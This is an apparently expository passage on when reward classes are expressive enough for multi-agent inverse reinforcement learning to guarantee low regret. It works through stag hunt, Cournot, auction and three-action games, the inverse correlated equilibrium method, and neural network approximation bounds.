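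If $W \le 1$, adding $r$ to the class leaves the matching error at $\varepsilon$. Müller proves that sums with $W \le 1$, and limits of such sums, are the only functions we can add without increasing the distance between any pair of distributions.

His examples include a class that suits actions with a natural order, such as bids: the threshold functions, each equal to 1 if the bid is at least $t$ and 0 otherwise. Matching them to within $\varepsilon$ means that for every $t$, the learned and expert probabilities of bidding at least $t$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The functions we can add without loosening this bound are those whose total variation, the sum of all their rises and falls, is at most 1. The expected value of a payoff with total variation $V$ therefore differs by at most $V\varepsilon$ between the learned and expert behavior.

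One example is a sealed-bid auction with two bidders, in which bids run from 0 to 1 and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If a bidder values the item at 1 and the rival bids 0.4, the bidder's payoff is 0 for bids below 0.4, jumps to 0.6 just above 0.4, and falls to 0 at a bid of 1, for a total variation of 1.2. The rival's payoff changes only once as this bidder's bid rises, from the rival's profit to zero. If neither bidder values the item at more than 1, every payoff in this game has a total variation of at most 2, so the threshold functions pass the check with an error of at most $2\varepsilon$.

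Weighted sums also help when the utilities are unknown. Papers on inverse games often assume that each utility function is a weighted sum of known features of the joint action, as *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) does. We then only have to check each feature as if it were a utility function, rather than the infinitely many possible sets of weights. The absolute weights multiply the error. Waugh and colleagues similarly replace strong rationality under every set of weights with a finite set of constraints. They show that if a prediction violates these by at most $\nu$, its regret exceeds the observed regret by at most $\nu$ times the sum of the absolute weights.

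### When the class only comes close

Often no weighted sum gives the payoff exactly. Suppose that for some $f$ in the class, $|r(a) - f(a)| \le \delta$ at every action $a$. We can go from $r$ to $f$ under the learned strategy, switch to the expert strategy, and go back from $f$ to $r$:

$$D_j(r) \le \underbrace{\delta}_{\text{learned}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{switch}} + \underbrace{\delta}_{\text{expert}} = \varepsilon + 2\delta.$$

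If every function on the list is within $\delta$ of a class member, each step of the proof loses at most $\varepsilon + 2\delta$, and the regret bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi; u) \le \mathrm{Reg}(\pi^E; u) + (2N-1)(\varepsilon + 2\delta).$$

If we only approximate $r$ by a constant plus a weighted sum, the error is $W\varepsilon + 2\delta$. Larger weights increase the first term but may reduce the second by giving a closer fit, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues state their version of the bound as the best value over all such trade-offs. For a guarantee before any learning has happened, the fit has to be good at every action, including those that neither the expert nor the learned player takes. Neural network rewards usually rely on approximation, since they can approximate most functions without representing them exactly.

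*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) provides a single-agent precedent. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a residual, the shortfall of the paper's feature-matching learner grows at most in proportion to the largest residual.

The term $2\delta$ is often larger than necessary. The misfit $r - f$ matters only for actions that the two strategies play with different probabilities, so we can replace $2\delta$ with $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute differences in probability. That sum is 2 if the strategies have no action in common, but only 0.1 if the learned player moves 5% of its probability from one action to another. A similar refinement exists for games whose payoffs are estimated. The standard result, due to Tuyls and colleagues, is that if every payoff estimate is within $\tau$ of the truth, players in equilibrium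 under the estimates can gain at most $2\tau$ by switching in the real game. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) finds this bound too loose and uses the equilibrium to determine which errors count.

Approximate containment also measures how far the indifferent player's class falls short. Against L, player 2's payoff is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the closest constant is 0.5. This gives $\delta = 0.5$ and an allowance of $2\delta = 1$, which equals the difference in payoff between A and B that the class of constants cannot represent.

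### A game with three actions

With three actions, a class can contain non-constant functions and still miss something important. In this game, player 1 chooses x, y or z, and player 2's payoff is always zero:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: x | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: y | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1: z | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

The expert playing as player 1 always chooses y and gets 2, the highest payoff in the game. The experts' regret is therefore 0 whatever player 2 does. To keep the focus on player 1's class, suppose the learned player 2 plays exactly as the expert player 2 does.

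Let player 1's class be linear in a single feature $f$, worth 0 at x, 1 at y and 2 at z, with a weight between −1 and 1 and any constant. The payoffs and their closest fits are:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff against L | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Closest fit, $2.5 - f$ | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff against R | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Closest fit, $0.5 + f$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both fits are off by 0.5 at every action. No linear function has a smaller maximum error, because a linear function's value at y is the average of its values at x and z, while each payoff's value at y is 1 more than the average of its values at x and z. So $\delta = 0.5$.

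The expert's average feature is 1. Suppose Abbeel and Ng's method starts with the strategy "always x", whose average is 0. It finds the reward that gives the expert the largest advantage over x, which is $f$. The optimal strategy for that reward is "always z", whose average is 2. No weight now makes the expert better than both x and z, so the search stops. The method then mixes the two strategies to get as close as possible to the expert's average, and half x and half z gives exactly 1.

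The match is perfect, with $\varepsilon = 0$ for every reward in the class. But the learned player 1 never takes the expert's action. Its expected payoff is 1 whatever player 2 does, and it could get 2 by always playing y, so its regret is 1.

The allowance $\varepsilon + 2\delta$ is also 1, so the bound for a single replacement is exact in this game. The overall bound of $(2N-1)(\varepsilon + 2\delta) = 3$ is much less useful because no player can gain more than 2.

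A method that returns only a reward also can't guarantee utility matching with this class. The only rewards in it that make y optimal are constants, and under a constant reward every strategy is optimal, including "always x". Feature matching, which Fu and colleagues count among the utility-matching methods, avoids this problem by choosing a strategy directly. Theorem 4.2 still applies, since its proof requires only that the returns match.

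Adding the squared feature $f^2$, which is 0 at x, 1 at y and 4 at z, solves the problem. The expert's average of $f^2$ is 1, but the mixture of x and z has an average of 2. Only the expert's strategy matches the averages of both features. Since $f^2 - f$ is 0 at x and y and 2 at z, and the expert's average of it is 0, a learner that matches both averages never plays z. Without z, it can only reach an average $f$ of 1 by always playing y. If we run Abbeel and Ng's method again with both features, it tries x, then z, and then finds a reward proportional to $2f - f^2$. This reward is highest at y, so the method finds the expert's strategy on its third attempt.

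The learning method doesn't have to change, because the reward is still linear in its weights. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) notes more generally that utilities linear in the unknown parameters can be quadratic in the players' decisions.

The payoffs are now exact weighted sums, $2 + f - f^2$ against L and $3f - f^2$ against R, so $\delta = 0$ and $W$ is 2 against L and 4 against R. If we instead add a function $g$ that is 1 at y and 0 elsewhere, the payoffs are $2 - f + g$ and $f + g$, and $W = 2$ in both cases. Either addition lets the class represent every function of the three actions, but for the same matching error $\varepsilon$, the guarantee with $g$ is twice as tight.

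### Finding what is missing

If a class fails in a finite game, meaning that $r$ is not a constant plus a weighted sum of class members, there are always two strategies under which every function in the class has the same expectation but $r$ does not. This follows from linear algebra, because there must be a list of numbers, one per action, that sums to zero and is orthogonal to every function in the class but not to $r$. In the example, the list is (1, −2, 1). Its positive entries, rescaled to sum to 1, give the equal mixture of x and z, and its negative entry gives y.

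If the class allows weights of any size, the expectations of $r$ under the worst such pair differ by exactly $2\delta$. We therefore can't improve the allowance without knowing something about the strategies the learner will return.

Such a pair also helps in deciding whether the reward class needs another feature. A class for drivers, for example, might be unable to distinguish "always drive at 50" from "drive at 30 half the time and at 70 the other half". It needs another feature if any driver's payoff depends on the difference.

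A computer can find both $\delta$ and the pair by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For each function $r$ on the list, and for a chosen limit $W$ on the weights, the problem is to

$$\text{minimise } \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big| r(a) - c - \sum_m w_m f_m(a) \Big| \le \delta \ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \sum_m |w_m| \le W.$$

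If the weights have no limit, the solution of the dual problem, which most solvers report as well, gives the pair of strategies.

### The check, step by step

It pays to keep a separate error for each pair of players, because the worst case may apply to only one of them. Let $e_{ij}$ be a limit on the change in player $i$'s payoff when player $j$ switches strategy. The proof replaces player $i$ once and every other player twice, so

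$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi; u) \le \mathrm{Reg}(\pi^E; u) + \max_i \Big[ e_{ii} + 2\sum_{j \ne i} e_{ij} \Big].$$

If every $e_{ij}$ equals $\varepsilon + 2\delta$, this is the bound given above. In the three-action game, $e_{11} = 1$ and the other errors are zero, so the bound falls from 3 to 1, which is the actual regret. The check then goes as follows:

1. For each player $j$, list every player's payoff as a function of $j$'s action, once for each combination of pure strategies of the others. For $j$'s own payoff, the observed strategies of the others are enough. If the utilities are unknown weighted sums of features, list the features instead and multiply the resulting errors by the largest absolute weights.
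2. Remove functions that are constant, and keep only one of any group that differ by a constant.
3. Fit each remaining function by a constant plus a weighted sum of functions in $\mathcal{R}_j$, and record $W$ and $\delta$.
4. Where $\delta$ is too large, find two strategies that the class can't distinguish but the payoff can. Add a function that separates them and repeat step 3.
5. After learning, compute the matching error $\varepsilon_j$ for each player. Set $e_{ij}$ to the largest value of $W\varepsilon_j + 2\delta$ among the functions that came from player $i$'s payoff.
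6. Put these errors into the bound and compare the result with the range of the payoffs. If the bound is larger than the range, the class has passed the check but the guarantee is still uninformative.

For the stag hunt with 5% lapses and a class containing only $s$, the hunter's own payoff against the observed partner has $W = 1$, so $e_{ii} = 0.05$. The other hunter's payoff has $W = 4$, so $e_{ij} = 0.2$. The bound is $0.05 + 2 \times 0.2 = 0.45$, in a game whose payoffs range from 0 to 4.

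## When utilities are linear

Fu and colleagues expect the expressivity condition to be easy to meet in practice. In their first example, each utility function is linear in the players' states and actions. Averaging over the other players keeps it linear, so a class of linear single-agent rewards is enough.

The argument is correct. In a normal-form game, a utility function of this kind has the form

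$$u_k(a_1, \dots, a_N) = c_k + b_{k1} \cdot a_1 + \dots + b_{kN} \cdot a_N,$$

where each action is a number or a list of numbers. Averaging over everyone except player $j$ replaces the other actions with their means, which leaves $b_{kj} \cdot a_j$ plus a constant. Since this works for every player's payoff, linear functions of $a_j$ meet even the fuller condition that covers other players' payoffs. (In a Markov game, players can still influence each other's transition probabilities, whatever form the payoffs take.)

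But papers on games use "linear" in several senses. A utility function may be additive, like the one above, with a separate term for each player's action. It may be multilinear, or linear in each player's action when the others are fixed, which allows products of actions. Or it may be a weighted sum of known features of the joint action, which can be any functions of it. Linear rewards are enough for additive and multilinear utilities, but weighted sums of features can require a much larger class.

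### Additive utilities

If utilities are additive, player $i$ should choose whichever action maximises $b_{ii} \cdot a_i$, whatever the others do. Some versions of the prisoner's dilemma have this form. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. If $a_i$ is 1 when player $i$ cooperates and 0 when player $i$ defects, player 1's payoff is $3a_2 - a_1$, and defecting is always better. Each player's action greatly affects the other's payoff but doesn't influence what the other chooses.

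We can also prove a much better bound than Theorem 4.2 for these games. The other players' terms appear in player $i$'s payoff both before and after it switches, so they cancel. If the learned player's average of $b_{ii} \cdot a_i$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, its regret exceeds the expert's by at most $\varepsilon$, however many players there are. The condition on the reward class is easiest to meet in these games, but it is hardly needed, because the class doesn't have to contain any other player's payoff and IESAR is just solving $N$ unrelated problems.

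### Products of actions

The stag hunt is not additive. If 1 stands for stag and 0 for hare, hunter 1's payoff is

$$u_1 = 2 - 2a_1 + a_2 + 3a_1 a_2,$$

and the product $3a_1a_2$ is what makes hunter 1's best action depend on hunter 2. If hunter 2 goes for stag with probability $q$, the induced reward is $(3q - 2)\,a_1$ plus a constant. Its slope runs from −2 to 1 and changes sign at $q = 2/3$, the probability in the mixed equilibrium. The induced reward is linear for every $q$, and only its coefficients change.

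In any multilinear game, a learner that matches each player's mean action also preserves every expected payoff, provided the players randomise independently. The average of a product of different players' actions is then the product of their averages.

*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* considers a broader case, in which each utility is linear in the player's own action but its coefficients can depend on the opponents in any way. A player's own induced rewards are still linear, but this is not enough for Theorem 4.2, which also requires each player's class to contain the other players' payoffs.

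For example, suppose two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, player 1's payoff is $a_1(a_2^2 - 0.3)$, and player 2's payoff is always zero. Both payoffs are linear in the player's own action. The experts play $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 0.5$, which is an equilibrium because $0.25 - 0.3$ is negative. A learned player 2 who chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability has the same mean action, but the average of $a_2^2$ is now 0.5. If the learned player 1 still plays 0, it could gain 0.2 by switching to 1. Player 2's class needs the feature $a_2^2$, even though player 2's own payoff doesn't depend on it.

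Whether a game is multilinear also depends on how we represent the actions. If we give each of $n$ actions its own indicator, equal to 1 for that action and 0 for the others, every function of the action is linear in the indicators. Every finite game is then multilinear, but the linear class rules out no function of the action. Linearity narrows the class only when we describe the actions with fewer than $n$ numbers. In the game with actions x, y and z, the linear class failed because the payoffs were not linear in the single feature, which took the values 0, 1 and 2.

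### Features of the joint action

Much recent work uses the third sense of "linear". *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), for instance, assumes that the payoff in a two-player game is $w \cdot \phi(a_1, a_2)$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $w$. To analyse one player's choices, it averages the features over the opponent's mixed strategy. In general, the induced reward for player $j$ is

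$$r(a_j) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}_{a_{-j} \sim \pi_{-j}}\big[\phi(a_j, a_{-j})\big].$$

The induced reward is linear in $w$, but the averaged features change with the opponents. A class built from the features averaged over the observed opponents contains the induced reward for those opponents and possibly no others. To meet the condition, the class must span each feature as a function of $a_j$ at every combination of the other players' actions. With $d$ features and $M$ combinations, that could require $dM$ functions, although a player with $n$ actions never needs more than $n - 1$ non-constant functions.

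The game with actions x, y and z shows that this can happen even with one feature ($d = 1$), player 1's payoff. That payoff is (2, 2, 0) against L and (0, 2, 2) against R, and neither vector is a constant plus a multiple of the other. The class therefore needs two non-constant functions, which together with a constant can represent every function of three actions.

A linear class can also have more features than it needs. In its traffic experiments, *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* gives each driver at a crossing eight weights, on features such as urgency and the risk of a near-collision. But for given arrival times, a driver can only wait or go, so a single non-constant function is enough.

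The class stays small if each joint feature is the product of a function of $a_j$ and a function of the other players' actions, because averaging over those actions then changes only the coefficient of the function of $a_j$. Cournot competition has this form, but a first-price auction does not.

### Cournot competition

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce at the same time, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms can each produce up to 5 units at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price is $10 - q_1 - q_2$. Firm 1's profit is

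$$q_1(10 - q_1 - q_2) - q_1 = 9q_1 - q_1^2 - q_1 q_2.$$

If firm 2's average output is $m$, the induced reward is $(9 - m)\,q_1 - q_1^2$, which is highest at $q_1 = (9 - m)/2$. Firm 2 may randomise in any way it likes, but only its mean matters:

| Firm 2's mean output | Firm 1's induced reward | Firm 1's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9q_1 - q_1^2$ | 4.5 |
| 3 | $6q_1 - q_1^2$ | 3 |
| 5 | $4q_1 - q_1^2$ | 2 |

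The features $q_1$ and $q_1^2$ therefore cover firm 1's profit against every opponent. They also cover firm 2's profit, which depends on $q_1$ only through the term $-q_1q_2$. In equilibrium each firm produces 3 and earns 9.

The features must include the square of output, $q^2$, which someone who had heard that linear utilities need only linear rewards might leave out. Suppose the experts always produce 3 and we run Abbeel and Ng's method with the single feature $q$, starting from an output of 0. The next candidate is an output of 5, and the method then mixes the two, producing 0 with probability 0.4 and 5 with probability 0.6. The mean output is 3, which matches the experts exactly. But the average of $q^2$ is 15, compared with 9 for the experts, and profit falls from 9 to 3. Each learned firm could gain 6 by always producing 3.

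The check from the previous section predicts this quite accurately. The best linear fit to $q^2$ between 0 and 5 is off by at most $\delta = 3.125$, so the allowance is $2\delta = 6.25$. Firm 2's profit is linear in $q_1$ and adds no error, so the bound on regret is also 6.25.

The choice of features affects the bound, even among features that span the same functions. Suppose each learned firm always produces 2.9. The error is then 0.1 on $q$ and 0.59 on $q^2$. Firm 1's profit against the observed rival is $6q_1 - q_1^2$, so the absolute values of its weights sum to 7. The other firm's profit has a weight of at most 5. With $\varepsilon = 0.59$, the bound is $7\varepsilon + 2 \times 5\varepsilon \approx 10$, which is more than either firm earns in equilibrium.

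If we replace $q^2$ with $(q - 3)^2$, the error on this feature is 0.01, so $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.1. Firm 1's profit against the observed rival is now written as $9 - (q_1 - 3)^2$, which has a single weight of size 1, and the bound falls to $\varepsilon + 2 \times 5\varepsilon = 1.1$. Centring the feature on the observed output makes the bound about nine times tighter, though it is still far above the actual regret of 0.0225.

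The number of features per firm doesn't have to grow with the number of firms. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* simulates 20 firms selling in seven markets, each able to supply only some of them. A firm's profit in a market depends on its output there, the square of that output, and that output times the total supply. Two features per market are therefore enough, or at most 14 per firm.

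This depends on the shape of the demand curve. If the firms could together produce more than 10 units and the price stopped falling at zero, firm 1's profit would have a kink at $q_1 = 10 - q_2$. The kink moves when firm 2's output changes, so every new output level for firm 2 would add a function that the others can't reproduce.

### A first-price auction

The sealed-bid auction in the previous section was a first-price auction, since the winner paid its own bid. If a bidder values the item at $v$ and wins ties, then its expected payoff from bidding $b$ is $(v - b)$ times the probability that $b$ is at least $m$, the highest rival bid, as *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025) explains. Against a known $m$, the payoff is zero below $m$ and $v - b$ from $m$ upwards. Here is the payoff for a bidder with $v = 4$ who can bid 0, 1, 2 or 3:

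| Highest rival bid | Bid 0 | Bid 1 | Bid 2 | Bid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting each row from the one above gives (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0). Together with the last row, these span every function of the bid. The class therefore needs four dimensions, or three non-constant functions, since constants don't affect the match.

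Finer bid grids require more reward functions. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) uses a grid of $K + 1$ bids and describes the rivals by the probability that their highest bid falls on each one. A reward class for this auction needs $K$ non-constant functions. If bids run from 0 to 1 dollar in one-cent steps, the class needs 100 such functions, compared with two for a Cournot firm.

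Extra bidders don't increase the number, because $K$ functions and a constant already generate everything. A different tie-breaking rule doesn't reduce it. In *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026), the auction picks a winner at random from the highest bidders. This changes the payoff at the tied bid, but each rival bid still contributes a different function.

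The bidder's utility is a weighted sum of two joint features: whether the bidder wins, with weight $v$, and how much it pays, with weight −1. The reward class still needs 100 functions, even though these two weights completely describe the bidder's motives.

The earlier shortcut, under which a player's own payoff needs checking only against the observed opponents, does not avoid this. It reduces the bidder's own payoff to two features, the probability of winning and that probability multiplied by the bid, but the class must also contain the rivals' payoffs. A rival that bids $b'$ earns its profit only if this bidder bids less than $b'$, so each possible $b'$ adds another step. Fu and colleagues learn auction valuations with a class that has the bidder's value as its only parameter and leaves these steps out.

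Fu and colleagues also smooth their auctions, so that the probability of winning rises gradually with the bid. This turns each step into an S-shaped curve whose position still depends on the rivals' bids. A reward class that represents these curves exactly would generally be just as large, although a few features might approximate them well.

For a given matching error, using more functions doesn't necessarily make the bound worse. With the threshold functions from the previous section, the bound is $2\varepsilon$ whether there are ten bid levels or a thousand. But the learner has to match a separate average for each threshold.

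### Matching feature averages

A linear class is useful mainly because a learner that matches the demonstrations' feature averages also matches their average reward under every reward function in the class, without knowing the weights. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents matching feature averages as one way to define similarity between learned behaviour and the demonstrations.

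In a normal-form game whose reward classes meet the expressivity condition, an exact match means that no payoff changes when any player switches between the expert strategy and the learned one, whatever the other players do. The learned players therefore have exactly the same payoffs and regret as the experts under every set of weights. Each player's feature averages can also be computed from that player's own record.

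Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm, which found the expert's strategy in the game with actions x, y and z, gets within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's averages of $k$ features in a number of rounds that is at most of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon},$$

which doesn't depend on the number of states. The final mixture needs at most $k + 1$ of the policies, so a Cournot firm with two features would mix at most three output levels.

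They also bound the number of demonstrations. For features between 0 and 1 and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In a one-step game $\gamma = 0$, so for two features, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, about 1,750 are enough. The guarantee covers the behaviour only. As Abbeel and Ng point out, the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward.

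### Keeping the joint features

Waugh and colleagues use linear utilities without averaging out the other players. For each joint outcome $a$, player $i$ has a list of known features $\phi_i(a)$ and a utility $w \cdot \phi_i(a)$, where the weights $w$ are unknown. The players share these weights, though adding features can give them separate preferences. The method predicts a distribution $\hat\sigma$ over joint outcomes in which the players' actions may be correlated, as they would be if the players followed a traffic light.

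A deviation $f$ is a rule by which one player changes its action, such as "go for hare whatever you were going to do". For each deviation by player $i$, define the average change in that player's features:

$$\rho_f(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\big[\phi_i(f(a)) - \phi_i(a)\big].$$

The player's gain is then $w \cdot \rho_f(\sigma)$. Strong rationality means that for every $w$, the largest gain under $\hat\sigma$ is at most the largest gain under the experts' distribution $\sigma^E$.

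Waugh and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the weighted-average constraints mentioned earlier, which are linear and finite in number. For every deviation $f$, there must be non-negative numbers $\eta_f(g)$ that sum to 1 and satisfy

$$\rho_f(\hat\sigma) = \sum_g \eta_f(g)\, \rho_g(\sigma^E).$$

If $\rho_f(\hat\sigma)$ is a weighted average of the experts' vectors, $f$'s gain is the same average of the experts' gains, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Otherwise, a plane separates $\rho_f(\hat\sigma)$ from all of the experts' vectors, and the direction perpendicular to that plane gives weights under which $f$ gains more than any deviation would have gained the experts. Waugh and colleagues call the set of distributions that satisfy the constraints the inverse correlated equilibrium (ICE) polytope. It always contains the experts' own behaviour, so it is never empty.

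The method does not need the expressivity condition. $\hat\sigma$ already includes the other players' predicted behaviour, so no single-player reward has to stay accurate when the opponents change. For the first-price auction, the two joint features are enough.

We apply the constraints to the stag hunt, with the payoff in the table as the only feature and experts who always hunt stag. An expert who switches to hare loses 1, and one who stays with stag gains 0. At (Hare, Hare), a hunter who switches to stag loses 2. Since −2 is not a weighted average of −1 and 0, the polytope excludes (Hare, Hare), even though (Hare, Hare) is an equilibrium of the real game.

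The reason is that "every $w$" includes negative weights. Hunters who wanted the lowest possible payoff would gain 2 by leaving (Hare, Hare) and only 1 by leaving (Stag, Stag). If we know that the weights can't be negative, we can use a looser condition that only requires each gain to be at most a weighted average of the experts' gains, and (Hare, Hare) passes. The choice of possible weights therefore matters here in much the same way as the choice of $\mathcal{U}$ does for IESAR.

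Many distributions usually satisfy the constraints, so Waugh and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy. For the stag hunt with non-negative weights, this distribution puts a probability of about 0.37 on (Stag, Stag), 0.26 on (Hare, Hare) and 0.18 on each of the other two outcomes. No hunter can gain by deviating, but the average payoff is only 2.55, while the experts earn 4, so low regret alone doesn't preserve payoffs. Waugh and colleagues therefore suggest an optional constraint that each player's average joint features equal the experts'. In this example, only (Stag, Stag) satisfies it.

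### What the joint method gains and costs

Because the method compares whole joint distributions, errors don't build up from one player to the next. If the constraints hold exactly, the prediction has no more regret than the experts, and the bound doesn't include the $2N\varepsilon$ term from Theorem 4.2.

The method also needs little data. According to Waugh and colleagues, the number of observations required grows only with the logarithm of the number of deviations and features. In their simulated routing game, seven drivers each choose one of four routes, which gives 16,384 joint outcomes. With at most 112 deviations and four features, their bound implies that about 1,960 observations are enough to estimate every regret to within 10% of its largest possible value at 95% confidence, if the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. The constant in the bound is four times smaller in the later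 version of the paper. In the simulation, the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. It predicted better than single-agent IRL run separately for each driver, but these tests measured prediction accuracy, not regret.

The advantage was smaller on real data. Waugh and colleagues used 2,205 observations of six hotel chains opening and closing hotels in Texas. Their method improved on a simple frequency model by 6.3%, compared with 4.3% for single-agent IRL. All the methods were about equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, so the difference came from predicting which chain would, where we would expect a model of the interaction to help.

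Apart from the heavy computation, the main drawback is that the prediction may need coordination that the players don't have. In the stag hunt prediction, each hunter goes for stag about 55% of the time. If they did so independently, each could gain 0.19 by always going for hare. Two-player constant-sum games are an exception. If the experts are at an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, the players' marginal strategies from the prediction form a $2\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

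Waugh and colleagues' method produces a weight vector for each deviation rather than a single utility function, and they suggest averaging these vectors to get one estimate. They use the learned weights to predict behaviour in new games with the same features, such as the routing game with an extra highway, where their method beat logistic regression.

Some published results for "ICE" are weak evidence about the maximum-entropy method of Waugh and colleagues because they concern a different method. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* tested a 2013 linear-programming method by Bestick and colleagues, which doesn't use maximum entropy. That method recovered utility weights less accurately than a maximum-likelihood alternative, with an average error of 0.111 against 0.017 in one traffic test.

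For continuous actions, such as output levels, listing the joint outcomes is impossible. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* keeps the joint features but chooses weights that minimise the sum of the players' possible gains at the observed actions. This is a convex problem, and each step only requires a best response for each player. In simulations with 20 firms, the method predicted new equilibria well at noise levels where an older method based on first-order conditions failed. These two methods coincide when utilities are linear in a player's own action, so the advantage comes from the curvature of the payoffs. Unlike Waugh and colleagues' method, the suboptimality-loss method has to solve for an equilibrium to turn the learned weights into a prediction. With either of them, someone has to know the right joint features before learning starts.

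## Whether neural network rewards meet the condition

Fu and colleagues also suggest meeting the expressivity condition without choosing features. They argue that a highly expressive reward class, such as neural networks, "will likely encompass" the induced rewards. They concede that this argument is "not a precise statement" and rely on their experiments, in which neural rewards led to joint strategies with low regret.

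The simplest useful network has one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$R(a) = c + \sum_{k=1}^{m} v_k \max(0,\; w_k \cdot a + b_k).$$

The function $\max(0, x)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. When the action is a single number, each unit contributes a function that is zero on one side of a kink and a straight line on the other. The number of units, $m$, is the network's width.

### Where networks clearly succeed

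In a finite game, a wide enough network is certain, not just likely, to meet the condition. If a player has $n$ actions, represented by $n$ different numbers, then a network with $n - 1$ units can fit any $n$ payoffs by joining them with straight lines. For the auction with 101 possible bids, 100 units are therefore enough. At that width the network can represent every function of the action, so it is equivalent to a table of payoffs.

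Networks are more attractive when actions are continuous. In the Cournot game, a class containing only output $q$ missed the curvature of the profit function, and the allowance for this misfit was 6.25. Ten ReLU units can approximate $q^2$ between 0 and 5 by ten straight pieces:

$$q^2 \approx 0.5\max(0, q) + \sum_{j=1}^{9} \max(0,\; q - 0.5j).$$

After subtracting a suitable constant, which doesn't affect the match, the error is at most $\delta = 0.03125$. The allowance $2\delta$ falls to 0.0625, a hundredth of its former value. Reversing all the signs and then adjusting the first coefficient gives the firm's profit against any rival output, to within the same error. The best argument for using a network is that nobody had to know that the square of output mattered.

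### What universal approximation leaves open

The general result behind this example is the universal approximation theorem. On a bounded, closed set of actions, two-layer networks can approximate any continuous function with an error below any chosen positive bound at every action, which is the kind of approximation the check on a reward class requires. But *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* (2020) describes the theorem as fundamental to the theory and of little impact in practice. The theorem guarantees that a close enough network exists, but doesn't specify its width or guarantee that training will find it.

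The restriction to continuous functions excludes one of the games above, the first-price auction with continuous bids. In that auction, the bidder's payoff against a rival bid of 0.4 jumps from 0 to 0.6 at 0.4. A ReLU network is continuous, so its error near 0.4 must be at least 0.3, however wide the network is. The allowance is then at least 0.6, the size of the whole jump. A steeper slope narrows the range of bids where the error is large, but the bidder's best bid is just above 0.4, inside that range. Restricting bids to a finite grid removes the problem, as does the smoothing that Fu and colleagues applied to their auctions.

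Steeper slopes also need larger weights. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that if a function has no best approximation among networks of a given size, the weights must grow without limit in any sequence of those networks whose error approaches the smallest possible value. This happens with step functions when we measure error by an average over actions.

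For continuous payoffs, the required width depends on the function. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes the Barron space, the natural family of functions for two-layer networks. Its norm measures roughly how much total weight a network needs to produce a function. *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) states that, for functions in this space, the largest error falls in proportion to $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the width. *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary* (2020) proves a rate of $1/\sqrt{m}$ for a different version of the space, using weights that stay bounded however small the error becomes.

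The expected payoff against a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs against pure strategies, and the norm of an average is never larger than the largest norm among the functions averaged. So if a given width is enough, by these bounds, for the payoffs against every combination of pure strategies, it is also enough for those against every mixed strategy.

The number of players still matters, because the regret bound multiplies the allowance $2\delta$ by $2N - 1$. If $\delta = 1/\sqrt{m}$, for example, limiting the misfit's contribution to the bound to at most 0.1 requires a width of 3,600 units with two players and 144,400 with ten. The required width grows roughly with $N^2$. These are worst-case figures. In the Cournot example, the error falls much faster, in proportion to $1/m^2$.

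### Limits and penalties on the weights

Utility matching needs a bounded reward class, so training methods restrict the weights. Fu and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute values of all the parameters. For a network with one hidden layer, changing this limit changes the size of the rewards the network can represent but not their shapes. Multiplying every parameter except the constant $c$ by $t$ multiplies the non-constant part of the reward by $t^2$, so a limit of 50 instead of 100 allows the same shapes at a quarter of the size. The matching error $\varepsilon$ then shrinks by a factor of four, and the multiplier $W$ needed to recover the real payoffs grows by a factor of four. Their product $W\varepsilon$ doesn't change, but $\varepsilon$ does, so values of $\varepsilon$ obtained under different limits shouldn't be compared.

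A fixed limit excludes some functions that greater width would otherwise reach. With a limit of 100 and a single number as input, the slope can't exceed $50 \times 50 = 2{,}500$, even with a million units. *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via $\epsilon$-Greedy Exploration* (2022) cites a general result that any continuous function that two-layer networks can approximate efficiently with bounded weights, in a suitable sense, belongs to a Barron space. For functions outside that space, adding units eventually stops being a good substitute for larger weights.

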